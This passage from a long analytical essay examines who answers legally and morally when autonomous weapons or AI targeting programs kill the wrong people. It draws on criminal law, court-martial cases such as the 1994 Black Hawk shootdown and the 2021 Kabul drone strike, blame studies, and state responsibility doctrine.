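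He is right about the officer, but aiding and abetting is a doubtful charge against the programmer, because it means helping someone else commit a crime, and the officer committed none. The Rome Statute allows a court to convict a person who commits a crime through someone innocent, but that person must have the required intent. A programmer who hid the defect to keep a contract probably hoped nothing would happen. He was reckless, and under the Statute that is unlikely to be enough. An ordinary prosecution for manslaughter or fraud in his own country might be more promising, though it would depend on that country's laws and its willingness to expose a defence supplier. His lie makes it easier to prove what he knew.

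### Is the gap peculiar to machines?

Heller, a law professor who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, accepts that some errors by autonomous weapons will leave nobody criminally responsible. But he thinks this counts against the weapons only if they would make such errors more often than human soldiers do. People who object to the weapons often overlook how many mistakes by soldiers the law does not treat as crimes.

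In Heller's examples, wind carries bombs from a military base into a neighbourhood, a drone operator mistakes funeral mourners for Taliban fighters, and a soldier mistakes a child's stuffed animal for a grenade. He argues that none of these mistakes is a war crime if it is genuine, even if the belief behind it was grossly negligent.

He also argues that having many people involved can make accountability easier, though critics worry that programmers, reviewers and commanders will all blame each other. Prosecutors need only one person who knew about the danger, and the more people work on a system, the more likely it is that somebody did. For example, an operator who kept using a weapon after seeing it behave erratically could hardly claim ignorance.

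We can measure the gap by the number of wrongful deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible or by their share of all wrongful deaths, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 people in a campaign, and a court could convict someone for ten of those deaths. Machines doing the same work wrongly kill 40, and a court could convict someone for one. The number falls from 90 to 39, but the share rises from 90 to 97.5 percent. Heller's argument relies on the number. The share matters to people who think each victim's family is owed someone to hold criminally responsible. I think the number matters more, since 60 fewer people die, but that benefit depends on machines making fewer mistakes. Heller expects them to, though there is little evidence from real operations.

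Heller's comparison also works better for war crimes than for crimes in general. A grossly negligent American soldier may escape a war crimes charge and still be guilty of manslaughter or negligent homicide, so the law does not excuse human carelessness quite as broadly as his examples suggest. Whether it excuses carelessness about machines more readily will depend on how much trust in software courts consider reasonable, and there is hardly any case law on that.

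### Bo's reply

Bo, an international lawyer, objects to comparing humans with machines. Most armed forces plan to use people and software together, and their errors are hard to separate. For example, one person labels the training data, another decides that frequently changing phone numbers is a sign of being a fighter, the program produces a name, and an officer approves it in seconds. If the name is wrong, calling this a human error or a machine error leaves out most of what happened. Bo cites the idea of a "forced error", which a person makes but earlier parts of the system made inevitable.

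She also doubts that anyone has the figures for a fair comparison, since there are few statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong.

She disagrees with Heller mainly about whether the gap has to exist. She agrees that courts rarely punish mistakes in war, but she attributes this partly to choices. States wrote the law mainly to punish intended harm, and governments lack the will to pursue unintended harm. She sees the law's current leniency as a reason to change the law rather than to treat new weapons as leniently.

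She expects prosecutors to focus less on who launched an attack and more on who failed to supervise or stop it, as people move into supervisory roles. She also expects the required mental state to shift from intent towards knowledge and risk. Causation will depend on what the developer and the user could foresee, though it may be impossible to establish with some opaque models. These are predictions, because Bo had found no prosecution over a war crime committed with an AI targeting system. She fears that courts will instead blame the nearest operator for the system's failure, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

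Bo's point about linked errors seems right, and it fits both Kunduz and Minab. But an armed force could still compare a targeting team that uses a program with a similar team that doesn't, counting the mistakes of each team as a whole. Her argument is strongest for the middle rows of the table, where states decide how much carelessness to punish. It doesn't show that honest and careful people should be criminals, so the bottom row will still include deaths for which no one deserves prison.

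### Liability without fault

Some lawyers would close the gap with strict criminal liability, under which a prosecutor would have to prove what the accused did and what harm followed, but not what he knew or intended. Scharf and Bazzy oppose strict liability for war crimes. They report that Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake based one such proposal on joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the Yugoslavia tribunal set out in 1999. Under the broadest form of the doctrine, people who join a criminal plan are also guilty of further crimes that were a foreseeable result of it.

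Scharf and Bazzy answer that this form still requires foreseeability, so it is not liability without fault. Its legal basis is also weak, since the Cambodian court that tried Khmer Rouge leaders refused to apply it and the Rome Statute omits it. Strict liability would need a new treaty and an amendment to the Statute, and states are unwilling to negotiate them. Reopening the existing treaties might even let governments weaken the protections in them.

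Scharf and Bazzy propose instead that courts adapt two existing doctrines. The first is command responsibility, with programs treated as "digital subordinates". This has the difficulties with Article 28 described earlier. Under the second, accessory liability, courts would treat the program as a "digital co-perpetrator" and convict people who knowingly contributed to a system that made unlawful attacks more likely. This could apply to programmers, procurement officers and commanders as well as operators, and would give them less reason to avoid learning about a system's faults.

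Their model is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted him as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had helped supply weapons and coordinate the attack, knowing that the fighters were likely to commit crimes.

The comparison fails because Katanga's fighters meant to harm the villagers. The court convicted him under a provision that covers contributions to a crime by a group of people with a common purpose. The contributor must at least act "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime". A program is not a person, and a crew that honestly trusts it has no criminal purpose for anyone to know about. Scharf and Bazzy also write at one point that it could be enough if contributors "should have known", which is negligence, a lower standard than the one applied to Katanga. The proposal might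 be good policy, but judges could hardly adopt it without rewriting the provision. It would work better where commanders had already decided to attack civilians and a developer knowingly supplied the software.

### Punishing the unlucky

Whiting warns that if the threshold for criminal liability is too low, the soldiers the law is meant to guide will regard it as illegitimate. Part of the worry is that soldiers would go to prison for bad luck.

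This objection is very strong against strict liability. Suppose one reviewer checks every target thoroughly, so that only 0.5 percent of her approvals are wrong, and approves 1,000 targets during a war. Another checks nothing, is wrong 10 percent of the time, and approves 20. The careful reviewer has a 99 percent chance of approving at least one wrong target, while the careless one has an 88 percent chance. A rule based only on results would therefore be more likely to convict the careful reviewer.

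Recklessness avoids most of this, because the accused saw the danger and chose to take the risk, but negligence is harder. Haque has proposed a war crime of negligent killing for attackers who should have been aware of the facts that made their victims protected. Talbert and Wolfendale give a moral reason to take such carelessness seriously, which is that people can fail to notice a danger because they don't care enough about those it threatens. They suggest asking how much certainty American planners would demand if American civilians were at risk. If planners would insist on a second check in Ohio but left it out in Afghanistan, the omission suggests too little concern for Afghan civilians rather than just bad luck.

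The test is useful for judging policies, and Talbert and Wolfendale aim it largely at the military as an institution. It helps less in judging a tired operator who follows the procedure he was taught. Judges and panels also know the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easily others could have foreseen it. This bias is a reason to reserve the gravest charges for recklessness and treat negligence as a lesser offence, as American military law already does.

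Under any of these rules, an officer's criminal liability still depends partly on luck. If two officers skip the same check and only one of them kills a family, only that one can be guilty of homicide. Reckless endangerment is meant to cover the other, but investigators seldom examine an attack that hit the right target. Auditors could review randomly chosen approvals in targeting logs and find a careless officer before a mistake kills someone.

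## Courts-martial and lesser discipline

An American officer who kills the wrong people by mistake is far more likely to receive a disciplinary letter than a prison sentence. Commanders can choose among several responses, most of which require less proof than a criminal conviction.

### From retraining to trial

| Response | Who decides | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or counselling | Immediate commander | Only that the person needs it |
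| Letter of admonition or reprimand | A superior, often a general | Usually, that a failure was more likely than not |
| Removal from duty | Commander, sometimes after a board hearing | Poor judgment or skill, or simply a loss of confidence |
| Non-judicial punishment | Commander, unless the accused demands a trial | An offence, beyond reasonable doubt in the army but only more likely than not in the navy |
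| Court-martial | A judge or a panel of service members | An offence, beyond reasonable doubt |

Non-judicial punishment comes under Article 15 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the American forces. The U.S. Air Force's *AF won't court-martial F-16 pilots* explains the procedure. The commander tells the accused the charge and the evidence. The accused can consult a lawyer, then either let the commander judge the case, which is not an admission of guilt, or demand a court-martial. A general who finds that an officer committed an offence can take half of the officer's pay for two months, impose 30 days' arrest in quarters and 60 days' restriction to a set area, and add a reprimand. The punishment does not count as a criminal conviction.

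Before a general court-martial, which tries the most serious cases, an officer holds a hearing on the evidence and recommends what to do. A senior commander then usually decides whether to hold a trial. Since the end of 2023, prosecutors outside the chain of command have made that decision for murder and manslaughter. Commanders still make it for negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, the charges that fit most mistakes.

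A letter of reprimand can do lasting damage. In a case before the Army Board for Correction of Military Records (2024), a soldier was still trying to have a 2011 reprimand and a 2004 Article 15 record removed from his file.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters were patrolling northern Iraq, where a coalition had banned Iraqi aircraft to protect the Kurds. The pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the mistake and the discipline that followed. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other planes, knew that Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell the fighter pilots. The lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds and his wingman for two or three.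 At their speeds and distances, they were unlikely to see the markings.

Two air force commands investigated 14 officers. Nine received administrative letters, one received a reprimand under Article 15, and three received nothing. Only Captain Jim Wang, who supervised the controllers aboard the AWACS, stood trial. A panel acquitted him of dereliction of duty after five hours of deliberation, according to Ruane, in *Officer Cleared In 'Friendly-Fire' Shootdown*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force Captain Free Of Friendly Fire Charges* reported that Wang's lawyer had called him a scapegoat for a failure of the whole control system. Many relatives of the dead were angry that nobody else had faced a court-martial, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

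The investigators excused several people because of what somebody else had done. The officer who examined the AWACS crew advised against negligent homicide charges because the pilots' misidentification was an independent act that the crew could not have foreseen. The officer who examined the pilots thought the leader had reasonably taken a radio call from his wingman as confirmation that the helicopters were Hinds, so he charged only the wingman. A military judge then recommended dropping those charges because he thought the leader had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, which relieved the wingman of the duty to check. If the judge was right, the leader had not waited for the confirmation that excused him, but nobody then charged him.

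A targeting program could easily produce the same result. The operator would say he relied on the program's classification, and the developers would say they relied on him to check it.

The choice of investigator may also have mattered. An outside command investigated the AWACS crew and gathered new testimony. The pilots' own wing commander investigated them by relying on the existing accident report, which did not discuss the pilots' duty to report an unknown aircraft to the command officer aboard the AWACS. He still brought the more serious charge, negligent homicide.

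The air force returned to the case in August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing. Its chief of staff found that several officers' performance evaluations had left out their failures. He barred both pilots from flying for three years and barred Wang and two other members of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

### The bombing at Tarnak Farm

On the night of 17 April 2002, Major Harry Schmidt, an F-16 pilot in the Illinois Air National Guard, saw gunfire on the ground near Kandahar, Afghanistan. It came from Canadian soldiers training at Tarnak Farm. An AWACS controller told him to stand by and later to hold fire, and his flight leader warned him to make sure the people below were not friendly. Schmidt declared that he was acting in self-defence and dropped a bomb, which killed four Canadians and injured eight.

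The air force first charged Schmidt with manslaughter, among other offences. In June 2003 Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson offered him an Article 15 proceeding instead. Schmidt demanded a court-martial but changed his mind a year later. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*, Carlson found him guilty of dereliction of duty, took $5,672 of his pay and wrote that he had "acted shamefully". Carlson considered self-defence a pretext, because a pilot who felt threatened should have taken evasive action and waited at a safe distance for instructions. The Washington Times (2004) noted that the reprimand was unusually blunt, but also that Carlson could have confined Schmidt to quarters. Schmidt stayed in the Guard but could no longer fly air force aircraft. His flight leader, Major William Umbach, received a reprimand for failures of leadership and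 applied to retire.

### The drone strike in Kabul

Nobody was punished for the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the military expected another attack. It watched an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, drive around for eight hours and concluded that he was carrying explosives. He had been fetching water for his family because of a shortage in his neighbourhood, according to Justia Verdict, a legal commentary site. The strike killed him and nine relatives.

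Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved in the strike. The Pentagon's summary of his findings, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias (the tendency to fit new information to what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. He found no violation of law and left any discipline to the commanders. Two four-star generals recommended changing procedures but punishing no one, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved their recommendations. In December, the Pentagon press secretary, John Kirby, said the strike had not resulted from negligence, misconduct or poor leadership. *US Military Will Not Punish Personnel Over Deadly Errant Strike in Kabul* (Babb, 2021) quotes Steve Kwon, the head of the charity that employed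 Ahmadi, who asked how the military could take ten lives and "hold no one accountable in any way".

The commanders responded much as engineers would to a machine error. They looked for the steps that had failed, set out to change them, and treated the people who had carried out those steps as parts of a process. The case fits Heller's point that soldiers' mistakes, too, often go unpunished.

### Why the outcomes differed

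The number of deaths does not explain the outcomes, since the attack that killed the fewest people led to the harshest finding against an individual. The victims' nationality fits the outcomes somewhat better. The dead at Tarnak Farm were allied soldiers, and the Black Hawks carried American, British, French and Turkish officers as well as Kurds, while the dead in Kabul were Afghan civilians. But most of the victims at Kunduz were also Afghan, and the military disciplined 16 people for that attack.

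The factor that best fits all four cases is whether investigators found that somebody had disregarded an instruction. Schmidt had ignored an order to hold fire. At Kunduz some personnel had broken the rules of engagement, while in Kabul Said found the use of those rules "understandable". The Black Hawk case falls in between, because many people failed to follow procedures that several of them had not understood. Disobedience is also easier to prove than poor judgment. With only four cases, this is only a plausible pattern, and investigators who are reluctant to blame anyone may also be slow to find that someone broke a rule.

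The threat at the time probably mattered too. Kirby said that the recent deaths at the airport had influenced the decision about Kabul. An army general gave a similar reason when he reviewed the 2019 strike at Baghuz, in Syria. PBS's *Pentagon press secretary John Kirby holds news briefing* reports that he found the ground commander had made the best decisions he could with what he knew. Critics see a pattern in such cases. Human Rights Watch's *Where are the Detailed Pentagon Reports* (2022) contrasts them with the airport bombing, of which officials gave the public a second-by-second account.

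If soldiers are disciplined for disregarding instructions, operators of approved software will seldom be disciplined, because an operator ordered to rely on a program obeys by doing so, however bad the program is. An inquiry would then have to examine whoever gave the order. Senior officers can be held responsible in this way. After the Black Hawk shootdown, the general in charge of the whole operation in northern Iraq received an admonition and lost his command.

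### What punishment could do to a machine

Armed forces punish people for several purposes, and some of these make more sense for a machine than others.

Deterrence makes the least sense for an autonomous system. It works on people who know the penalty and want to avoid it, including those who have never committed the offence. It cannot stop a mistake that someone does not know they are making, though it can make them check more carefully first. Developers penalise a model's errors during training, but this adjusts the model's parameters directly and does not deter other models. A penalty meant to deter has to fall on the commanders who use a system, the officials who buy it or the company that makes it.

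The penalty needed to deter a company depends on how likely the company is to be caught. Suppose a manufacturer can save $5 million by skipping a set of tests, and there is a 5 percent chance that anyone will trace a wrongful attack to the omission. A company that cares only about money will skip the tests unless the penalty is more than $100 million, because 5 percent of $100 million is $5 million. Better logs would raise the chance of detection, so a much smaller penalty would be enough.

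Incapacitation, which means making someone unable to repeat the harm, suits a machine better than a person. A pilot who has killed people on his own side may be less likely than any other pilot in the air force to do it again, whereas an uncorrected program will make the same error whenever it gets the same inputs. An armed force can also withdraw every copy of the program it controls. But while the air force could easily spare two F-15 pilots, a force that withdrew its only air defence software would leave its troops exposed, so commanders will be tempted to keep a faulty program running. They could restrict it instead, for example by barring it from attacking aircraft. Generals considered a similar restriction for the lead F-15 pilot, whom they judged unfit for combat aircraft but suitable as an instructor in basic flying.

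Reform also works well for autonomous systems. The boards that considered whether the F-15 pilots should keep flying had volumes of evidence and the pilots' own testimony, but none of it could show how the pilots would act next time. Engineers can find out how a corrected program would act by replaying the case, as they could with the Tornado's track. Much of the reform after human errors doesn't involve punishment either. Within a day of the Black Hawk shootdown, commanders had added helicopter flights to the daily schedule that fighter pilots receive, and the military later made hundreds of other changes.

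Public condemnation is harder to assess. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment, unlike a mere penalty, expresses the community's disapproval. Schmidt's punishment was mostly disapproval, since $5,672 is a trivial sum for four deaths. When he complained that publishing the reprimand had violated his privacy, a federal judge ruled that the public's interest in the reprimand "clearly outweighs" his own, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

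Reprimanding a drone would be absurd, but a reprimand is also meant for people other than its recipient. The families of the dead Canadians could read that an American general thought the bombing shameful, and other pilots could read what he expected of them. After a machine error, an armed force could still declare the attack wrong, admit that its system had caused it and explain who had approved the system. But if those people had been careful, it would be false to call their conduct shameful, and the families would hear the armed force acknowledge the wrong without condemning anyone for it.

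### The retribution gap

Retribution is the idea that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer for what he did, whether or not this prevents future harm. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that automation will create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but no one deserves it. People who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment, and they will keep doing so as robots take over more tasks and cause more of the harm. But a robot cannot deserve to suffer, and its makers and users will often have done too little wrong to deserve punishment in its place.

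Sparrow argues that using such weapons is wrong, whereas Danaher predicts that people will want someone to punish and worries about what will happen if the legal system gives them no one. They may find a scapegoat or lose faith in that system.

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) surveyed 3,559 people in two studies. They wanted to punish automated agents that had caused harm, although they did not think that the agents had mental states or that punishing them would achieve deterrence or retribution. According to *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a review of research on the subject, it is largely an open question what would satisfy people instead of such punishment.

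One reply to Danaher is that some harms call for repair without punishment. Earthquake survivors need homes, money and safer buildings, but they do not usually need someone to blame. On this view, a wrongful attack by a well-tested machine creates duties to admit what happened, help the victims and correct the system. Steven Kraaijeveld went further in 2020, arguing that the retributive urge is an unreliable guide to what anyone deserves. Danaher had already noted that people who want to move the law away from retribution might welcome the gap.

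The comparison with an earthquake is incomplete, because people chose to build the weapon and send it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would think less of him if he felt no worse about it than a bystander did. An officer who launched a drone that killed a family can feel this kind of regret and express it to the survivors in person, even if he does not deserve punishment. The drone cannot, and if responsibility for the launch is spread over enough people, perhaps none of them will think the regret is theirs to express.

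Repair can replace punishment only if it takes place. In the Kabul case, the Pentagon promised the families payments and help leaving Afghanistan. When Kirby announced more than three months later that he expected no discipline, the families had received neither, and officials were still working out who qualified.

### Whom people blame

Danaher assumes that people will want to blame somebody for what machines do. Researchers have tested how people distribute the blame, mostly with vignettes, short invented stories that differ in one detail between groups of participants.

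In *AI in the Sky* (2019), the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues described a choice between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which could kill a child, and cancelling the strike, which could allow a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI. Of the participants who read about the AI, 72 percent were willing to judge it morally, compared with 51 percent of those who read about the autonomous drone. Those who were willing applied the same standard to all three, and more than 80 percent thought the missile should be launched.

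Participants, however, blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and this difference was smaller for the AI. Malle and his colleagues attribute this to the chain of command. The pilot's superiors had approved the strike, so a pilot who cancelled it was going against them. People were less inclined to see an AI as part of that hierarchy. Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, also conclude that people impose the same norms on artificial and human agents. People may therefore hold both to the same norms and still blame them differently for the same decision.

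Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found no general difference in how much people blamed an AI, a human or a group such as a company. Oddly, though, participants blamed an AI less when it caused harm than when it took the same risk and caused none, and in the harmful case they also thought it had known less. Stuart and Kneer suspect that participants were trying to avoid a responsibility gap. If so, people may shift blame from the machine to the humans around it when someone has been hurt.

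Results from other settings conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews some of them. In one experiment, people blamed an automated driver less than the human sharing control of the car when both had erred. In another, they blamed automated drivers more than human ones. The paper also notes that people can assign payment differently from blame. In one survey, they held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected the developers to pay more.

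All these participants were judging stories, but *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) describes a laboratory experiment with real money, run at a German university in 2019. Participants could do a task that affected someone else's earnings or delegate it, in one version to another participant and in the other to a machine. When the result was bad, people who had delegated to a human did not escape blame, as measured by the rewards they received, but those who had delegated to a machine were treated more leniently. Slightly more people delegated to the machine (41 of 73) than to another participant (35 of 76), though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

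If officers expect the same leniency, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon may be blamed less than one whose subordinates pull the trigger. This could be true alongside Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes too much of the blame, even though the two seem to conflict. The operator in a crumple zone still appears to be in control, while the delegator in the experiment had handed the task over completely. If both ideas are right, armed forces would have an unwelcome incentive to remove the human check altogether.

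### Error rates and support

People may accept the use of a machine in advance even if they would later blame someone for its mistakes. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested what affects this acceptance. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed operation against the Islamist insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone controlled by a human pilot or one that picks its own target. Each participant read one of five versions of the scenario and chose between the two drones.

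The researchers report odds ratios. The odds are the share of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who did not, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. The last column below gives approximate shares, calculated from these ratios and the 7 percent who chose the autonomous drone when the story gave no error rates.

| What the story said about the risk of hitting civilians by mistake | Odds ratio compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
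|---|---|---|
| Nothing about which drone was riskier | | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Somewhat lower for the autonomous drone | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | 1.2 | about 66% |

The last increase was small enough to be due to chance. A modest advantage in accuracy therefore persuaded about half of the participants, and a large one persuaded few more. Roughly a third still preferred the human pilot even though they knew he was much more likely to hit civilians, so error rates do not fully explain the preference.

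In the fifth version the risks were equal, but the story added that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. The addition made no detectable difference. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57 percent thought it would be harder to establish legal accountability for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no more likely to reject it. This is evidence against the idea that the responsibility gap is the public's main objection to these weapons. People may still care about accountability, since one sentence in a story may not have convinced them that anyone would answer for the deaths.

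Part of the initial reluctance seems to come from pessimism about the technology. The researchers gave another 300 people the version without error rates and asked them to guess the risk of a mistake. These participants put it at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the other drone.

The effect of error rates extends beyond Americans. *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to a summary by Peace Research Center Prague, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, and support for the weapons was highest in China. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey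 of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that views on military AI partly reflect views on AI in general.

Opinion polls give a less detailed picture. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinions shifted when the question supposed that another country was building them. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out that someone who opposes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, so their answer to such a question may have nothing to do with autonomy. An experiment that makes people choose between two armed drones avoids this problem.

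But the experiments have their own weaknesses. Participants were given error rates as facts, whereas a commander has test results that may not apply to a particular village, and the public may have only the manufacturer's word. Participants also spent only a few minutes reading about possible deaths, and they saw no photographs or funerals and heard no official denial that later proved false. Most of these studies measured either which weapon people would choose beforehand or whom they would blame in a story, so an armed force cannot learn from them how the public will react to an actual mistake. Earlier research found that people can lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it err, so someone who chose the autonomous drone because it was safer might turn against it the first time it attacks the wrong target.

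Unlike the participants, who were American volunteers, people in the village would suffer from either drone's errors. They might care more than the participants about who answers for those errors, but they might equally care more about having fewer of them.

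## State responsibility and compensation

A villager whose brother died in such an attack would need money for the funeral and for his brother's children, whether or not an officer went to prison. The state that sent the drone is usually best able to pay. State responsibility is a state's legal duty to answer for breaches of international law attributable to it. It exists alongside criminal law and depends much less on anyone's state of mind.

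### Attribution, breach and repair

The International Law Commission, a group of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the general rules in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

A soldier's conduct is easy to attribute to a state because an army is an organ of the state. The state is responsible for what its soldiers do on duty, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. In 2005 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, applied this rule to Ugandan troops who had killed and looted in eastern Congo. It held Uganda responsible whatever the troops' orders had been, and did not have to find any individual soldier guilty. In 2022 it set the compensation at $325 million, including $225 million for deaths, injuries and other harm to people.

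A state responsible for a breach must stop it if it is continuing and, where circumstances require, give assurances that it will not happen again. The state must also repair the harm in full, by restoring what people lost, paying for it, or acknowledging the wrong and apologising. If the breach came from a faulty targeting program, stopping it could mean restricting every copy until engineers had corrected the fault.

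Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI raises no unique problems for the law of state responsibility, because the mental state of the people involved is in principle irrelevant. That removes several of the difficulties a prosecutor faces in proving individual guilt. At Kunduz, perhaps no one person knew enough to be guilty, but headquarters and the crew belonged to the same state, which is responsible for the conduct of both. A government also could not escape responsibility by showing that its operator and the developer had each relied on the other. The decision to use a program in an attack is the state's conduct, even though the programming may be the work of a private company and not attributable to the state.

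An opaque model is also less of an obstacle, because a court could often decide the case from what the weapon hit and what checks the armed force had made, without learning why the software mistook a bus for a missile launcher.

Compensation requires a causal link between the breach and the harm. If an officer skipped a feasible check that would have revealed nothing, the state may have breached its duty to take precautions without owing the victims' families compensation for the deaths.

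### Whether an honest mistake is a breach

A state has no duty of reparation under these rules unless it has breached an obligation, however many people its forces kill. Pacholska illustrates this with a hypothetical case. A base near a front line has an automated defensive gun that can detect people as well as missiles. One night, villagers fleeing an attack run through the fields towards the base, carrying machetes to protect themselves. They do not respond to lights and audio warnings, and the software classifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander consults human sentries, who agree with the software, then authorises the gun to fire. In the other, the gun is fully autonomous and fires without confirmation.

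Lawyers disagree about whether the first version involves a breach, assuming the commander had no other way to check. Some read the duty of distinction as purely objective. The treaties forbid making civilians the object of an attack without mentioning intent, but the definition of the corresponding grave breach adds the word "wilfully", which would be unnecessary if the ordinary rule already required intent. Others reply that directing an attack at civilians implies some intent to attack civilians, which an honest and reasonable mistake rules out. They can also appeal to the maxim that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

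Pacholska finds the second view defensible and better supported in practice, though she calls the support modest. In 2005 a commission deciding claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia declined to hold Eritrea responsible for damage from shelling because there was no evidence that Eritrea had targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London described the principle of distinction as prohibiting "intentional attacks against civilians". Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions.

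Support for the narrower rule is fairly thin. The commission dealt with damage from shelling, not with gunners aiming at civilians they believed to be soldiers. The London case was about arms exports to Saudi Arabia, and the court may not have needed the remark to decide it. The three governments would benefit from the narrower rule if their own forces made a mistake.

The dispute affects fewer cases than one might expect, because mistaken attacks often involve a failure to check. If American officers ignored warnings that their intelligence on Minab was old, as CNN's sources say, the United States probably breached its duty to take precautions, even if the officers were sincerely mistaken about the school.

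Pacholska has no doubt that the state is responsible in the second version, with the fully autonomous gun, because the commander's decision to use a weapon that skipped a feasible check is attributable to the state. In the first version, the sentries made that check and also saw a threat. The same villagers die in both versions, but on the view she finds defensible, only the families in the second have a claim.

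A state may also plead that its weapon malfunctioned. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, an event beyond the state's control that excuses the breach. A missile whose fin snaps off in flight would be an example. She thinks a design failure could be different, and she warns against treating every failure of military AI as a technical error. The commission's articles also bar a state from pleading force majeure if it has assumed the risk of the event. An armed force that uses a classifier after tests showed one error in 1,000 decisions has arguably assumed the risk of that kind of error.

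### Treating a weapon as an agent of the state

Under existing law, a state's responsibility for an autonomous weapon depends on the actions of a person, such as the commander who deployed it. Pacholska worries that this could be unfair to the commander. A weapon might pass its legal review and still attack civilians when he uses it in conditions like those of the tests. Establishing the state's responsibility would then require showing that he acted wrongfully, and he could face disciplinary or criminal charges as a result.

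For such cases, Pacholska proposes attributing the weapon's conduct directly to the state. She limits this to machine-learning weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework. No such weapons existed when she was writing. She starts from a 1949 opinion in which the International Court of Justice described an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". If the rule on state organs also covered agents, and if agents could include objects, a state would answer for the weapon much as it answers for a soldier. The weapon would gain no rights or moral standing. Pacholska suggests this as a way the law might develop, and leaves open how rules written for state organs would apply to an object.

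One difficulty is the word "person". Pacholska concedes that the court had human agents in mind, and a drone is very different from a UN envoy. A government can also avoid the unfairness she wants to prevent without a new category, since it can accept responsibility for an attack and pay compensation without bringing charges against the commander. No rule of state responsibility requires it to discipline him.

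A more serious objection is that her proposal settles attribution but not breach. Attribution is usually the easier of the two to establish, because armed forces rarely launch a weapon without an officer's decision. If the duty of distinction is objective, the state would be responsible whenever the weapon attacked civilians. But if the duty includes some element of intent, it is unclear whose intent would count. A government could argue that its "agent" never intended to attack civilians, or that a misclassification was the machine's equivalent of an honest and reasonable mistake. Courts would then have to decide what a reasonable classifier would have done.

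### Why victims seldom obtain a remedy

Victims may get nothing even when a state has clearly breached the law. Normally, only another state can bring a claim under the rules of state responsibility. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over Flight 655, and the two governments settled in 1996. A family whose own government is weak, hostile to them or allied with the attacker may have nobody to bring its claim. The court can also hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

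Families who sue a foreign state in their own courts usually face state immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not judge another state's official acts. German forces deported an Italian, Luigi Ferrini, to forced labour in 1944. In 2004, Italy's highest court of appeal allowed him to sue Germany. In 2012, the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing such cases, even though the conduct had been criminal. Some national courts don't accept this limit. Ukraine's Supreme Court decided in 2022 that Russia could not rely on immunity for harm caused by its invasion. Relatives of the people killed in Zaporizhzhia could therefore probably win a judgment in Ukraine, though getting Russia to pay it would be much harder.

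Victims could also try to sue in the attacker's own courts. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence. But it excludes claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war and claims arising in a foreign country.

Relatives of passengers on Flight 655 tested the combat exception in *Koohi v. United States*, which a federal appeals court dismissed in 1992. The court held that the fighting in the Gulf counted as a time of war, though Congress had not declared one, and that in combat the government owes no duty of reasonable care to people its forces attack, even by mistake. The relatives had also sued companies that helped build the Aegis system, alleging that it was defective. The court dismissed those claims too because, in its view, holding the manufacturers liable would impose the duty of care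 that Congress had excluded. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection for contractors extends.

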